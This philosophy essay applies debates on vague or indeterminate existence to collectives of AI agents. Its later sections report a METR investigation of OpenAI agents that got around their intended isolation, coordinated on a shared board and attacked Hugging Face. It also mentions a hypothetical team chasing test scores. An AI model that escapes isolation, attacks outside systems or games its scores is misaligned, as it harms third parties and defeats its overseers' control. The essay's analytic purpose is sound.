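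Positive vague existence is close to the *de re* claim that van Inwagen and Korman avoided. Nobody can properly assert it of anything, but Castillo-Gamboa, like Sud, denies that this makes it incoherent. He leaves open whether it is possible and argues only against the negative form.

He wants to replace "something" with its precisifications, and it is unclear what the precisifications of "actually" would be. He therefore paraphrases the negative form without that word:

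∃pp(Tpp ∧ O∃x[¬∃y(y = x) < pp])

Here "pp" stands for some propositions, "Tpp" means that they are all and only the truths, and "<" means "is one of". The formula means that the truths are such that it is open that there is something whose non-existence is one of them. We must first take the propositions that are in fact true and only then ask what is open, just as we take the actual facts about Korman's family and then ask whether he could have had a sister who does not actually exist.

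### The argument from determinate vagueness

The argument has three premises:

1. If composition is restricted, then there are some things of which it is determinate both that it is indeterminate whether they have a fusion and that nothing is a borderline fusion of them.
2. If there are such things, it is open that existence is negatively vague.
3. It is not open that existence is negatively vague.

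Therefore composition is not restricted.

Castillo-Gamboa supports the first premise with Sider's series of cases. If there is no determinate cut-off between the heap of wood and the chair, some stages are borderline. He also thinks we know that nothing is a borderline fusion of the pieces at these stages, in contrast to the table with the loose piece. On the usual view we can know only what is determinate, so if we know this, it is determinate. The only other way to reject the premise is to say that every borderline case is itself a borderline case of being borderline. He admits he has no conclusive argument against this, but he finds it implausible because we seem to know that particular cases, like the half-built chair, are borderline.

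For the second premise, let F mean "is a fusion of the two blocks", and suppose that their case is determinately borderline. He then reasons:

1. D∇∃xFx: it is determinate that it is indeterminate whether the blocks have a fusion.
2. O¬∃xFx: so it is open that they have none.
3. O(¬∃xFx ∧ ∇∃xFx): so it is open that they have none *and* that it is indeterminate whether they have one.

The last step holds because whatever is determinate is compatible with whatever is open.

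Suppose that what line 3 describes as open is the case. Then nothing is a fusion of the blocks or a borderline fusion of them, so for each thing there is, it is determinate that if it exists, it is not their fusion. But it is still open that the blocks have a fusion. Since that fusion couldn't be any of the things there are, it is open that there is something that is identical to none of the things there actually are. In the two-thing world, for example, neither block could turn out to be the fusion, so the fusion in the other admissible world must be something new.

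To avoid begging the question, Castillo-Gamboa takes "nothing is a borderline fusion" to mean that, for each thing, either it is determinate that *if it exists* it is a fusion, or it is determinate that if it exists it is not. He includes the condition because the simpler claim, that everything is either determinately a fusion or determinately not one, would imply that any fusion determinately exists, which his opponents deny.

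He also avoids the principle ∀xDGx → D∀xGx, on which whatever is determinately true of each thing is determinately true of everything. This counterpart of the Barcan formula rules out negative vague existence from the start. He instead uses the weaker principle that if each thing is determinately G, then it is determinate that anything that is not G is actually nothing. This allows for exceptions, provided they do not actually exist.

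### Why "something" can't mean that

For the third premise, Castillo-Gamboa relies on a pair of principles:

- **Precisifications:** if a sentence containing "something" is open, and none of its other expressions has more than one precisification, then the sentence is true when we replace "something" with one of its precisifications.
- **Logical Determinism:** every precisification of "something" obeys all the logical truths that "something" obeys.

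Suppose it is open that there is something which actually is nothing. Apart from "something", this claim contains only expressions like "not", "is identical to" and "is one of", which Castillo-Gamboa takes to be precise. By Precisifications, "something" has a precisification, "something₁", such that the sentence is true when "something₁" replaces "something" in both places. So something₁ is such that the truths include that it is not identical to anything₁. But it is a logical truth that everything is something, so Logical Determinism implies that everything₁ is something₁, which contradicts the previous claim. Castillo-Gamboa thinks we know both principles and therefore holds that they are determinate, which lets him also use them in reasoning about what is merely open.

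This argument doesn't depend on Sider's principles Domains and Unrestricted. Castillo-Gamboa doesn't assume that two precisifications must differ over some object, or that each must include everything there is. A precisification may leave out the fusion of the blocks, as long as it leaves nothing out by its own standards. Many defenders of indeterminate existence already accept this requirement. Båve requires every precisification to obey the usual logical rules, and Torza says that this is part of what it means to be a precisification of a logical word.

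The argument also depends on distribution, the principle that if p is determinate and "if p then q" is determinate, so is q. Castillo-Gamboa uses it to combine what is open with what is determinate. In *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness*, Magidor argues that epistemicists should reject this principle, at least if they follow Timothy Williamson in treating vagueness as a kind of ignorance. But Barnes and Williams would find it hard to reject, because if p and "if p then q" are true in every admissible world, so is q.

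### Ways out and their costs

Castillo-Gamboa acknowledges that two kinds of opponent can avoid his argument. Markosian and Merricks accept a sharp cut-off, and Carmichael holds that there is always a definite object that is a borderline fusion. Neither view helps someone who wants existence to be indeterminate, because on both, what exists is settled. Both also require a substantive claim about composition. Castillo-Gamboa thinks much of the appeal of indeterminate existence was that it seemed to require no such claim. One could keep a moderate view of which material, social or abstract objects there are and simply say that existence is sometimes vague.

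A defender of indeterminate existence might instead say that every borderline case is a borderline case of being borderline. If knowledge requires determinacy, nobody could then know of any particular case that it is borderline. The series of cases would still give us a reason to believe that *some* stage is borderline, but the defender could no longer explain the view in the usual way, by giving an example.

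This reply is not enough for Torza either. In his model, *b* doesn't exist at point 1 but does exist at point 0, which is admissible from point 1. Existence is therefore negatively vague at point 1. Castillo-Gamboa believes that his third premise holds on every precisification. If it does, there can be no such point, so Torza has to reject Precisifications or Logical Determinism as well, and he accepts something very close to Logical Determinism.

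Torza does have a reason to doubt Precisifications, because he argues that we can't use two precisifications of "there is" in the same language. Suppose *z* exists₂ but does not exist₁. In Torza's logic, a thing exists if and only if it is identical to itself. The rules for "there is₁" then imply that *z* is not identical to itself, while the rules for "there is₂" imply that everything is. He concludes that no single language can contain both quantifiers. Castillo-Gamboa, however, generalizes about all the precisifications of "something" within one language. Båve can't give Torza's reply, because he describes many precise quantifiers side by side.

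Someone who uses three truth values can reject Precisifications more directly. A sentence with the value ½ is open, but there need not be any way to sharpen its words that would make it true. Van Inwagen also denies that quantifiers have semantic values, so on his view there is nothing to sharpen. He needs a reply of this kind because his table never gives "it is indeterminate whether p" the value ½, so every borderline case is determinately borderline. This approach gives up excluded middle and makes some contradictions no worse than ordinary borderline claims. *Vagueness and the Logic of the World* (2020), a dissertation that defends a three-valued theory of vagueness in the world, treats such departures from classical logic as unavoidable, on the grounds that theories that keep it, such as epistemicism, can't accommodate metaphysical vagueness.

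Barnes and Williams keep classical logic, but they seem to have a reply too. On their theory, a claim can be open even if no sharper meaning for its words would make it true of the actualized world. Suppose the two-thing world is actualized. "There is something which actually is nothing" is true in the three-thing world, because "something" ranges over what exists there, while "actually is nothing" concerns what exists in the two-thing world. If we put "something₁" in both places, both parts of the sentence concern the same domain, which makes it contradictory.

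Using the same precisification in both places makes sense if the indeterminacy comes from the word "something", because we would have to make the word precise in the same way wherever it occurs. It is much less clear why we should do so if the word's meaning is settled and the indeterminacy is in the world. Korman could have had a sister who does not actually exist, and nobody thinks this requires a sense of "something" in which something is nothing. But Barnes says that "there is" has several precisifications, so to give this reply she would have to treat them as ways for the world to be, not as more precise meanings of the words. Båve can't do that, because he defends vagueness in the quantifier itself, so the argument seems to be a greater threat to his view than to hers.

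## Could a collective of AI agents be indeterminate in existence?

The examples of indeterminate existence so far have been half-built chairs, organisms at the beginning or end of life, and words just coming into use. Groups are another candidate, because people often form a club or a company gradually. AI agents often seem to form groups gradually too. These agents are language models that work on a task over many steps by using tools and sending messages. Van Inwagen, Barnes and Williams developed their theories for other cases, so they might not accept every detail of applying them to AI agents.

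### Membership, agency and existence

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit count something as an agent if it represents its environment, has motivations, and can process both and act on them. A group is an agent if the group itself, and not only its members, meets this condition. For example, a company may aim to keep wages down even though nearly everyone who works there wants higher wages. When people talk about what "the market" wants, however, they are only summarizing what many buyers and sellers do. Friends who meet to discuss a book share an intention, but this doesn't seem to create another agent besides the friends.

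We can ask whether someone is a member of a group, whether the group is an agent, and whether there is a group at all. Someone who works for a company two days a week may be a borderline member, but the company exists either way, like the table with the loose piece. A company whose departments work against each other may be a borderline agent, but it still exists, just as Socrates exists although he is only borderline wise. The case is like the half-built chair only when it is unsettled whether there is a company at all.

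Work on AI agents has mostly dealt with agency. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, admits that he has no satisfactory answer to what makes something a real "superagent" rather than several agents that happen to be together. In practice, he asks whether it makes sense to model the collective as an agent by attributing beliefs and goals to it. Such a model can be more or less useful, so there will be borderline cases of agency, though not necessarily of existence.

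A reader's comment on Kulveit's post illustrates the difference with a small mathematical model. Two agents each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. A choice shows intent if, for some beliefs and preferences, it would be the only best choice. If both agents flip a coin, each may have intent individually, since each may want to match the other and believe that the other would avoid matching any fixed choice. But the pair has no collective intent. Two coin flips make all four results equally likely, so their expected value is the average of the four, and some fixed pair of choices is always at least as good. If one agent chooses heads and the other tails, the pair does have collective intent, because this would be the only best choice for someone who valued that result above the rest. The model can be applied to any set of agents, and the set exists whether or not it has collective intent.

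### What indeterminate existence would require

For it to be indeterminate whether some AI agents form a group, and for the world to be the source of this, five things would have to be true:

1. A group is a further thing, and not just its members under another name.
2. Some agents form a group and others do not.
3. The condition for forming a group has borderline cases.
4. In such a case, nothing that definitely exists is a borderline group of those agents.
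5. The indefiniteness does not come only from the looseness of words like "group" and "collective".

Even philosophers who accept the first condition disagree about how a group is related to its members. If members are parts, forming a group is a kind of composition. But a player's heart is part of the player, and it doesn't seem to be part of the team. Berrutti (2026) argues that accounts on which members are parts can't explain why a member's parts aren't also members. She holds that the members constitute the group, roughly as some bronze constitutes a statue, and that this relation has nothing to do with parts. The same problem arises for AI agents, since a chip that runs an agent isn't a member of the agent's team.

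If Berrutti is right, van Inwagen's special composition question doesn't cover groups, but we can similarly ask when some agents constitute a group. Indeterminate existence remains possible, because the principle ∇∃xFx → ∃x∇Fx doesn't involve parts and could fail when F is "is a group of these agents".

The fourth condition is harder to satisfy than it may seem, because several things definitely exist whenever AI agents work together. One is the set of agents, but unlike a team, a set can't change its members. There may also be a shared file, but it is a record of what the agents wrote and doesn't have them as members. If the agents all run on the same language model, that model is another, but it existed before they began to cooperate and may be running many unrelated agents. None of these seems to be even a borderline team.

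A more promising candidate is the agents' total activity. If the activities of any agents, however unrelated, together make up an event, then this event definitely occurs, and we might call it a borderline group. It would correspond to Carmichael's proto-chair, but Kovacs objects that, on some theories of events, there are no definite "proto-events".

### From separate agents to a team

Imagine twenty copies of a language model, each working on its own task with no access to the others. In the next stages, they can read a few lines of each other's notes, then more, until they all rely on a shared memory. They then begin to divide one large task among themselves, assigning a growing share of the work by agreement. Finally, they start to check each other's results, and in the last stage they catch nearly every error and reassign the work of any agent that fails.

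At the first stage there are twenty agents and no team. At the last stage, we would naturally say there is a team, which could replace any of its members and continue to exist. If a team is something in addition to its members, the last stage contains one more thing than the first. As with the chair, either some stage is a borderline case or a tiny change produces a team.

Programs can interact in exact steps, which provide many places to draw a sharp line for when a collective begins to exist, but no reason to choose one. Van Inwagen doubted that contact between a piece of chalk and a table has an exact beginning, whereas the first message between two programs can have one. The agents have no influence on each other before that message, so someone might draw the line there, but strangers who exchange one sentence are not a team. Later steps, such as adding one more line of shared text, are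 also exact, but none seems important enough to create anything.

Markosian can say that the team begins to exist at one of these steps, and that it is a brute fact which one. Merricks, who requires a composite object to have causal powers of its own, would probably deny that there is a team even at the last step, because the twenty agents together can do whatever the team can do.

### What theories of composition imply

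On universalism, any objects whatsoever have a fusion, so the agents have one at every stage. Universalists who believe in temporal parts can identify the team with a fusion of the agents' temporal parts from the period when they cooperate. As with Matthew the monkey, what exists is then settled, and the only open question is which of many such fusions "the team" refers to. But a universalist who agrees with Berrutti that a group is distinct from any fusion of its members still has to say when a group exists, and could face borderline cases again.

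Nihilists hold that neither teams nor computers ever exist, only simples in various arrangements. Van Inwagen defends indeterminate existence, but he would also say that the twenty agents definitely compose nothing at any stage, because their activity doesn't constitute a life.

For groups, the nearest equivalent of his view comes from the enactive theory of agency, which starts from how organisms maintain themselves. Ezequiel Di Paolo and Evan Thompson call a system autonomous if its processes sustain one another and would decline without this support. A plant's roots, stem and leaves form such a system. The plant also needs the sun, but the sun is not part of the system, because the plant does nothing to sustain the sun.

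Suppose two people run a painting business in which one finds the customers and the other paints. If the first stops, the second has nothing to paint, and if the second stops, the first has nothing to sell. The business may then be an individual in its own right, and it can survive if someone else takes over one of the jobs. Two people who agree to paint their house together aren't a system of this kind, because if one is injured the other can carry on alone. On this account, the jobs don't have to be done by people.

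On the enactive view, the twenty agents become a group when planning, carrying out and checking the work depend on one another. This dependence comes in degrees, since the work might slow a little, slow a lot or stop if the checking stopped. The enactive theory therefore supports the first three conditions, and is the position most favourable to indeterminate existence for AI collectives. But a defender still has to show that the borderline cases aren't just cases where it is unclear whether the word "sustain" applies.

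### Groups that depend on how we think of them

Many philosophers hold that social things depend on our attitudes. A banknote, for example, is money only because people treat it as money. Brännmark (2023), in *Three sources of social indeterminacy*, argues that if our ideas help to make social things what they are, we should expect a great deal of indeterminacy in the social world, because those ideas are often unclear and disorganized. He leaves open whether this indeterminacy is metaphysical, but suggests that even sceptics about metaphysical indeterminacy might accept it, because it ultimately comes from our ideas.

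Barnes tests whether indeterminacy has a worldly source by imagining that all our representations are precise. This test is difficult to apply here. Making "tall" precise doesn't change John's height, but if a club exists because people think of themselves as a club, making their thoughts precise might bring the club into existence or end it. The indeterminacy would disappear, but this wouldn't show that it had only been in our descriptions, because the club itself would have changed.

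*Are Social Kinds Vague and Does It Matter?* (2026) argues that theories on which shared attitudes fix what belongs to a social kind can't account for vagueness. According to the article, these theories imply that people know infallibly what belongs to the kind, which is incompatible with every account of vagueness. One could reply that shared attitudes may leave some cases unsettled, and that infallible knowledge of the attitudes would only reveal this. The article favors realist theories on which a social kind is a cluster of properties, so that something may have some of them and lack others. By contrast, *Social Kinds, Social Objects, and Vague Boundaries* (2021) uses vague boundaries as evidence that social categories depend on our thought.

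Most examples in this debate concern classification, not existence. The European Central Bank counts shares in money market funds as money and the Bank of England doesn't, but the shares definitely exist. Similarly, a conflict that is a borderline case of war definitely takes place, however lawyers classify it. These examples resemble the case of Socrates and "wise", so they don't support indeterminate existence without further argument.

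For AI agents, it also matters whose attitudes count. If agents form a group whenever outside observers treat them as one, then twenty isolated programs could become a group because a journalist described them that way. If the members themselves must accept that they are a group, we have to decide whether a program that writes "our team" accepts anything. A theory based on what the agents do avoids both problems.

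### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on tests of their hacking ability. It intended to keep them isolated from one another, but many found a way to communicate. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on one message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

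Which agents belonged to the collective is unclear. The figure of 1,200 covers agents that took part in the main board, but some agents communicated elsewhere, and an earlier board had been active for about five hours before the main one began. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90 per cent joined the attack, though METR notes that some may have taken part only briefly. Whether an agent that wrote one message belonged to the collective seems as unsettled as whether the loose piece belongs to the table.

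Considerable evidence suggests that the agents were organized. One agent started the main board with a request for help, and about ten hours later it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. The newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of others and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments made while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that derived from its assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the rest.

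The agents also developed rules for correcting mistakes and deciding who was in charge of what. An agent could ask others to hold off on an action, or veto it. When the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, another followed precedent, announced a countdown for objections and took over. The first agent later returned and thanked it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 of them posted keys for this.

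But the cooperation often broke down. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Others complained that someone had overwritten their work. Some agents traded favours, as separate parties with their own interests would, and one withdrew from a risky experiment because taking part might make it fail its own task. METR also relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, and warns that those systems may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. So even if the collective definitely existed, it may well be indefinite whether it was an agent.

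The best candidate for indeterminate existence is the collective's beginning. The first message came from one agent asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and three hours after that, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By 11 July, hundreds of agents were working on one project under several coordinators. If they were a group by then, in the sense that a company is, no single message seems to have created it.

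Its end is just as unclear. Early on 12 July many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators' AI analysis had classed as the main coordinators of the attack. A few carried on, and after 13 July a later wave of agents found the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. One group might have survived the loss of most of its members, or two groups might have used the same board. Defenders of group agents who think that groups survive changes of membership have to allow for both possibilities.

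On the enactive view, the collective's agents depended on OpenAI's computers without maintaining them, much as a plant depends on the sun. However, the activity on the board partly sustained itself. Assignments led to results, results led to new assignments, and messages drew in agents that had just found the board. This makes it reasonable to treat the collective as at least a borderline group.

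METR thinks the agents on the board achieved things that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. This comparison is between many agents working together and one working alone, so it doesn't show that anything existed besides the agents. There is strong evidence that it was indefinite which agents belonged to the group, and fairly strong evidence that there were borderline stages of organization. Neither finding establishes whether organization creates an object in addition to the agents.

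### Can experiments detect a group?

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl 2025) proposes tests for whether a system of AI agents is a mere collection or an integrated whole. In the main experiment, groups of ten agents running on GPT-4.1 played a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, see one another's guesses or know the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react to "too high" by lowering their guesses in the same way, the total may swing back and forth past the target, so they do better if they take on different roles.

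Riedl ran 200 groups of agents under each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona with a name, an occupation and personality traits. In the third, they received a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

One of his measures compares the whole group with its members taken separately:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

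Here Vₜ is the group's total error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is how far agent k's guess was above or below an equal share of the target. I(A; B) is mutual information, which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. S is positive when the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each agent's guess provides separately. This sum counts information more than once if several agents carry it, so S can be negative even in a group whose members jointly carry extra information.

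Another measure takes three agents at a time and calculates how much their guesses jointly reveal about the group's next error. Riedl also tested whether agents in the same group behaved in consistently different ways. He compared the information measures with their values on shuffled data, in which he had broken the links between agents or between rounds.

| Result | Rules only | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
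|---|---|---|---|
| The group's error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do | Yes | Yes | Yes, but on weaker evidence |
| Three agents' guesses jointly predict the next error | No | No | Yes |
| Groups whose agents differ consistently | Fewest | More | Most |

The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often the groups won. Neither the information that agents shared nor the information they carried only in combination predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both tended to do better. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Three gave similar results, but the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, largely failed to coordinate.

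These results show that instructions can change how agents coordinate even when the agents never communicate. But the results come from one simple game, and Riedl acknowledges that such quantities are hard to estimate from short runs. On the first measure, only about 3.5 per cent of the individual groups gave a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level, which is no more than expected by chance. The strong result comes from combining all 600 groups, so it doesn't identify particular groups as collectives.

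Some of this uncertainty is only ignorance, which better data would remove. But suppose we knew every score exactly. The two measures classify the groups differently, since all three conditions pass the first and only one passes the second. We could define "collective" by either measure, or by a certain minimum score. Those who think the indeterminacy is semantic will say that these are different ways to make the word precise, and that nobody has chosen between them. If it is instead metaphysical, as others think, then it is unsettled whether the agents form a further object. The two sides can agree about every score, just as two people can agree exactly how firmly the pieces of a chair are attached and still disagree about whether the pieces compose anything.

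The measures don't assume a further thing beyond the agents, either. The group's error is just a sum that we can calculate for any ten guesses, even if the agents played in ten different games. Riedl describes the extra joint information as a structural property of the relation between parts and whole, and notes that it also arises in very simple systems, such as models of how contagion spreads.

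Whether an AI collective could be indeterminate in existence depends on whether groups exist in addition to their members. Someone who believes that a company does, because its activities sustain one another, has good reason to say the same of a well-organized team of AI agents. They can also say that it was unsettled whether such a group existed during the first hours of the message board. Someone who thinks "the collective" is only a convenient way to talk about many agents can accept everything METR and Riedl report, and the only things they will find indefinite are who counted as a member and how to use the word "collective".

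## What goals could be attributed to a collective whose existence is indeterminate?

When many AI agents work together, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board in July 2026, we naturally ask what "the swarm" wanted, which assumes that there was a swarm. If it is unsettled whether the agents formed a group, some claims about the group's goals are unsettled too, but others are not.

### Three reasons why a goal may be unsettled

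It can be indeterminate whether a collective is trying to break into a company's servers even if the collective definitely exists. For example, the collective may be only a borderline agent, like a company whose departments work against each other. In *Collectives as Theoretical Entities*, Botting thinks groups have as good a claim as individuals to count as entities, but he denies that a group can be an agent in its own right.

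The collective may also be an agent whose goal is unsettled. Suppose a team of AI agents has always tried to raise its test scores, and whatever raised the scores also solved the tasks in the tests. The team's past actions may not settle whether its goal is high scores or solved tasks. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, describes a similar case. Before Newton, people used "heavier than" almost only for objects near the Earth's surface, where mass and weight go together almost perfectly, so nothing determined whether they meant mass or weight. But if one object had both more mass and more weight than another, it was determinately heavier. Similarly, an action that both raises the scores and solves the tasks determinately serves the team's goal.

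In both examples, there is a definite thing, and it is unsettled whether that thing pursues a certain goal. The examples therefore fit the principle ∇∃xFx → ∃x∇Fx, with "pursues this goal" as F. The principle fails when the collective's existence is unsettled.

### A world with a collective and a world without one

Suppose it is indeterminate whether some agents form a collective, but any collective they form definitely has the goal G of breaking into the servers. On the Barnes and Williams theory, there are then two admissible worlds, one with no collective and one with a collective that pursues G. The members do the same things in both worlds, each working on its own task. Let H be a different goal, such as protecting the servers.

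| Claim | World without a collective | World with a collective | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some collective pursues G | false | true | indeterminate |
| No collective pursues G | true | false | indeterminate |
| If there is a collective, it pursues G | true | true | determinately true |
| If there is a collective, it pursues H | true | false | indeterminate |
| Some collective pursues H | false | false | determinately false |
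| Each member pursues its own task | true | true | determinately true |

In classical logic, "If there is a collective, it pursues G" means that every collective of these agents pursues G. In the world without a collective, this claim and the corresponding claim about H are both trivially true, because there are no exceptions. In the world with a collective, the claim about H is false. So only the claim about G is determinate, and we can assert it without taking a position on whether there is a collective.

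The conditional is determinate only because the collective's goal is determinate. If a third admissible world contained a collective that pursued H, both the collective's existence and its goal would be unsettled. We could assert only that any collective pursues either G or H.

The indeterminacy about G has to be *de dicto*, as in Barnes's account of existence. It is indeterminate whether there is a collective that pursues G. We can't say that there is a collective of which it is indeterminate whether it pursues G, because that is false in the world without a collective, and in the other world the collective definitely pursues G. It is a similar mistake to say that the agents' collective "half wants" to break into the servers, because it is unsettled whether there is a collective to want anything.

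### Talking about "the swarm"

People rarely speak this carefully. They usually say "The swarm pursues G", using a name that may not refer to anything. How we should classify this sentence depends on our view of names that don't refer.

On one view, a simple sentence is false if it contains a name that refers to nothing. "The swarm pursues G" is then false in the world without a collective and true in the world with one, so it is indeterminate, just like "Some collective pursues G". "It is not the case that the swarm pursues G" is also indeterminate, but "Either the swarm pursues G or it is not the case that it does" is determinately true.

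On another view, the sentence is neither true nor false if the name doesn't refer. "The swarm pursues G" is then true in one world and has no truth value in the other. It is neither determinately true nor determinately false, but it still doesn't meet Barnes and Williams's condition for being indeterminate, because it isn't false in any admissible world. Someone who holds this view has to extend Barnes and Williams's bivalent theory to sentences that may not express a claim.

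On both views, it can be unsettled whether "the swarm" refers to anything. This is consistent with the obvious principle that if the swarm exists, then "the swarm" refers to it, provided the word "refers" is also indeterminate and its indeterminacy is tied to the name's. Field resolves a conflict of this kind in this way. The principle is then true in both worlds, because "the swarm" refers to the collective in the world that has one, and in the other world there is no swarm and the name refers to nothing.

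Many speakers may use "the swarm" to mean the agents, as one might use "the neighbours" to mean several people. The name then definitely refers, but "The swarm pursues G" is about what the agents do together and leaves open whether a collective exists in addition to them. We can avoid these complications by saying that if the agents form a collective, it pursues G.

### Believing what is unsettled

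Suppose an investigator knows everything the agents wrote and did, and concludes that it is indeterminate whether any collective pursued goal G. How confident should she be that a collective pursued it?

Field thinks she should have no confidence in this claim or in its negation. He models an agent's degree of belief in a claim A by the probability that A is *determinately* true:

Q(A) = P(DA)

Suppose she is not yet sure that the case is indeterminate. She assigns a probability of 0.2 to the claim that there is determinately a collective that pursues G, 0.3 to the claim that there is determinately none, and 0.5 to the claim that it is indeterminate. Her degree of belief in "Some collective pursues G" is then 0.2, and in its negation 0.3. Once she is certain that it is indeterminate, both are 0. But her degree of belief that one or the other is true is always 1, because excluded middle is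 determinately true. So Field keeps classical logic but gives up the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. P is used only to construct Q, which represents what the agent really believes.

This model is meant to distinguish questions that have no factual answer from those whose answer we can't discover. We may never know some details of a black hole's interior, but we can reasonably assign probabilities to them. Field thinks that if there is no fact about whether Joe is rich, it is misguided even to speculate.

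However, this attitude fits some theories of indeterminacy better than others. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, connects it with theories on which an indeterminate claim is not true, since we should have no confidence in a claim we know is not true. On the Barnes and Williams theory, "Some collective pursues G" is either true or false, so the investigator doesn't know that it is not true.

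She could instead treat the claim as she would if she were merely ignorant, and give it a probability such as 0.5. Williams considers the Barnes and Williams theory the most promising basis for this approach. Barnes and Ross Cameron apply the theory to the future in this way. It may now be unsettled whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, but we can still be more or less confident that they will. But people who are ignorant can look for evidence and hope for a particular outcome. This makes sense for floods, because the question will be settled tomorrow, but nothing will ever settle whether the agents formed a collective. It is also hard to see why the probability should be 0.5 and not 0.4.

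In 2012 Williams proposed that indeterminacy is "normatively silent", which suggests that knowing a claim is indeterminate isn't enough to tell us what attitude to take to it. Eklund replied that this may mean only that "indeterminacy" is a label for several phenomena, each of which calls for its own attitude, but this is one of the traditional views that Williams rejected. If Williams meant something more radical, Eklund thinks Williams's arguments don't adequately support it. Williams has since described his position as the view that indeterminacy has several cognitive roles, which sounds closer to the first interpretation. On either reading, the investigator needs to know more than that the claim is indeterminate before she can decide what to believe.

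### Deciding with unsettled facts

The choice between these attitudes matters most when someone has to act. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) adapts van Inwagen's example of the "Cabinet", a machine that changes people so radically that it is indeterminate whether they survive. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter the Cabinet, and a person called Omega will come out. Alpha can spend his money on a party now or invest it so that Omega will be rich.

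If Alpha is Omega, investing is worth 100 to him and the party is worth 10. If he is not Omega, investing is worth −100 and the party −90. If the machine had a 50 per cent chance of killing him, investing would have an average value of 0 and the party −40, so he should invest. But Williams notes that when it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, we have no such rule for combining the two possibilities.

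He then argues that Alpha can't ignore what happens to Omega, however large the investment's return. If Alpha's own survival is what matters to him, ignoring Omega amounts to treating Omega as someone else, when it is supposed to be unsettled whether Omega is someone else. The same reasoning applies to collectives. An official who never holds a borderline collective responsible for anything, whatever is at stake, is in effect treating it as non-existent.

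### Whom to hold answerable

Suppose the agents did break into the servers, and an official must decide whom to hold accountable. She could hold the collective accountable, for instance by imposing rules on whatever the agents do together from now on. Or she could hold accountable only the individual agents and the companies that operate them.

A third option is to make the operators pay for the damage and leave open who is to blame. List (2021) argues in *Group agency and artificial intelligence* that regulators should permit autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents, or there is an arrangement for transferring liability, or both. Making the operators pay would be one such arrangement.

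Let the values of the three options be as follows:

| Option | If there is no collective | If there is a collective |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the collective answerable | 0 | 10 |
| Hold only members and operators answerable | 6 | 2 |
| Make operators pay and leave blame open | 3 | 3 |

Holding the collective answerable is worth nothing if it doesn't exist, because then nobody answers for the attack. If it does exist, holding only the members and operators answerable is worth little, because the main culprit escapes responsibility. The third option compensates the victims in either case but does little else.

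If the official treats the question as a matter of ordinary ignorance and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, the options have average values of 5, 4 and 3, so she should hold the collective answerable. If she gives the collective's existence a probability of 0.4, the averages are 4, 4.4 and 3, so she should hold only the members and operators answerable. Her decision therefore depends on a probability that nothing seems to determine.

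If she follows Field and has no confidence in either possibility, every weighted total is 0, so the totals don't help her choose. Field's paper is about belief, so we have to add a rule for action. A cautious rule is to assume the worst wherever she has no belief either way. The options are then worth 0, 2 and 3, and she should make the operators pay and leave blame open.

Williams recommends that people in such situations make up their minds. On his rule, an option is permissible unless it is determinately wrong. If the right option is the one with the highest value, then holding the collective answerable and holding only the members and operators answerable are each right in one admissible world and wrong in the other, so the official may choose either. But making the operators pay while leaving blame open is best in neither world, so it is determinately wrong. Williams describes his account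 as opposed to compromise.

He also thinks the decision commits her to deciding similar cases the same way. Suppose the same agents attack again, with the same options and values. If she holds the collective answerable both times, the total is 0 or 20, depending on whether there is a collective. If she holds only the members and operators answerable both times, it is 12 or 4. If she switches between the attacks, it is 6 or 12, which is not the best total in either world.

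Williams defends his rule by arguing that anyone who criticizes her must also take a side on the unsettled question. Someone who thinks she was wrong to hold the collective answerable, for example, must think there was no collective. A neutral observer can't condemn either choice. But Williams expects her to feel uneasy, since her way of choosing could just as easily have led to the opposite decision.

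The ban on compromise will seem wrong to many people. A doctor may rightly prescribe a drug that she knows is not the best if she doesn't know which of two others is best and the wrong one would kill the patient. An official might want to compromise for the same reason. A defender of Williams can reply that the doctor is guarding against a fact she doesn't know, whereas the official has no settled fact to guard against. This reply seems weak on the Barnes and Williams theory, because it may still be true that there was no collective, and in that case nobody has answered for the attack.

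Sometimes one option is right in every admissible world. In one of Williams's examples, you have promised a bower bird something blue, and you can bring it a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. His rule permits both, because the fork isn't determinately the wrong colour, but he thinks a good person will bring the spoon, since only bringing the spoon is sure to keep the promise. Similarly, if the operators failed to isolate their agents properly, they failed whether or not there was a collective, so the official can hold them answerable for that failure before she decides anything about the collective.

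### Does it matter whether there is a collective?

On one influential view of goals, the official may not need to ask whether the collective exists. Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do: from physical laws, from what it is designed to do, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He calls the third the intentional stance. On an interpretivist view, to have goals is to behave in ways we can predict well from this stance. Deborah Tollefsen has defended an interpretivist account of groups. In Jan Kulveit's dialogue on hierarchical agency, for example, it often makes sense to treat a company with a strategy as an agent, while a random crowd is better understood through the individuals in it.

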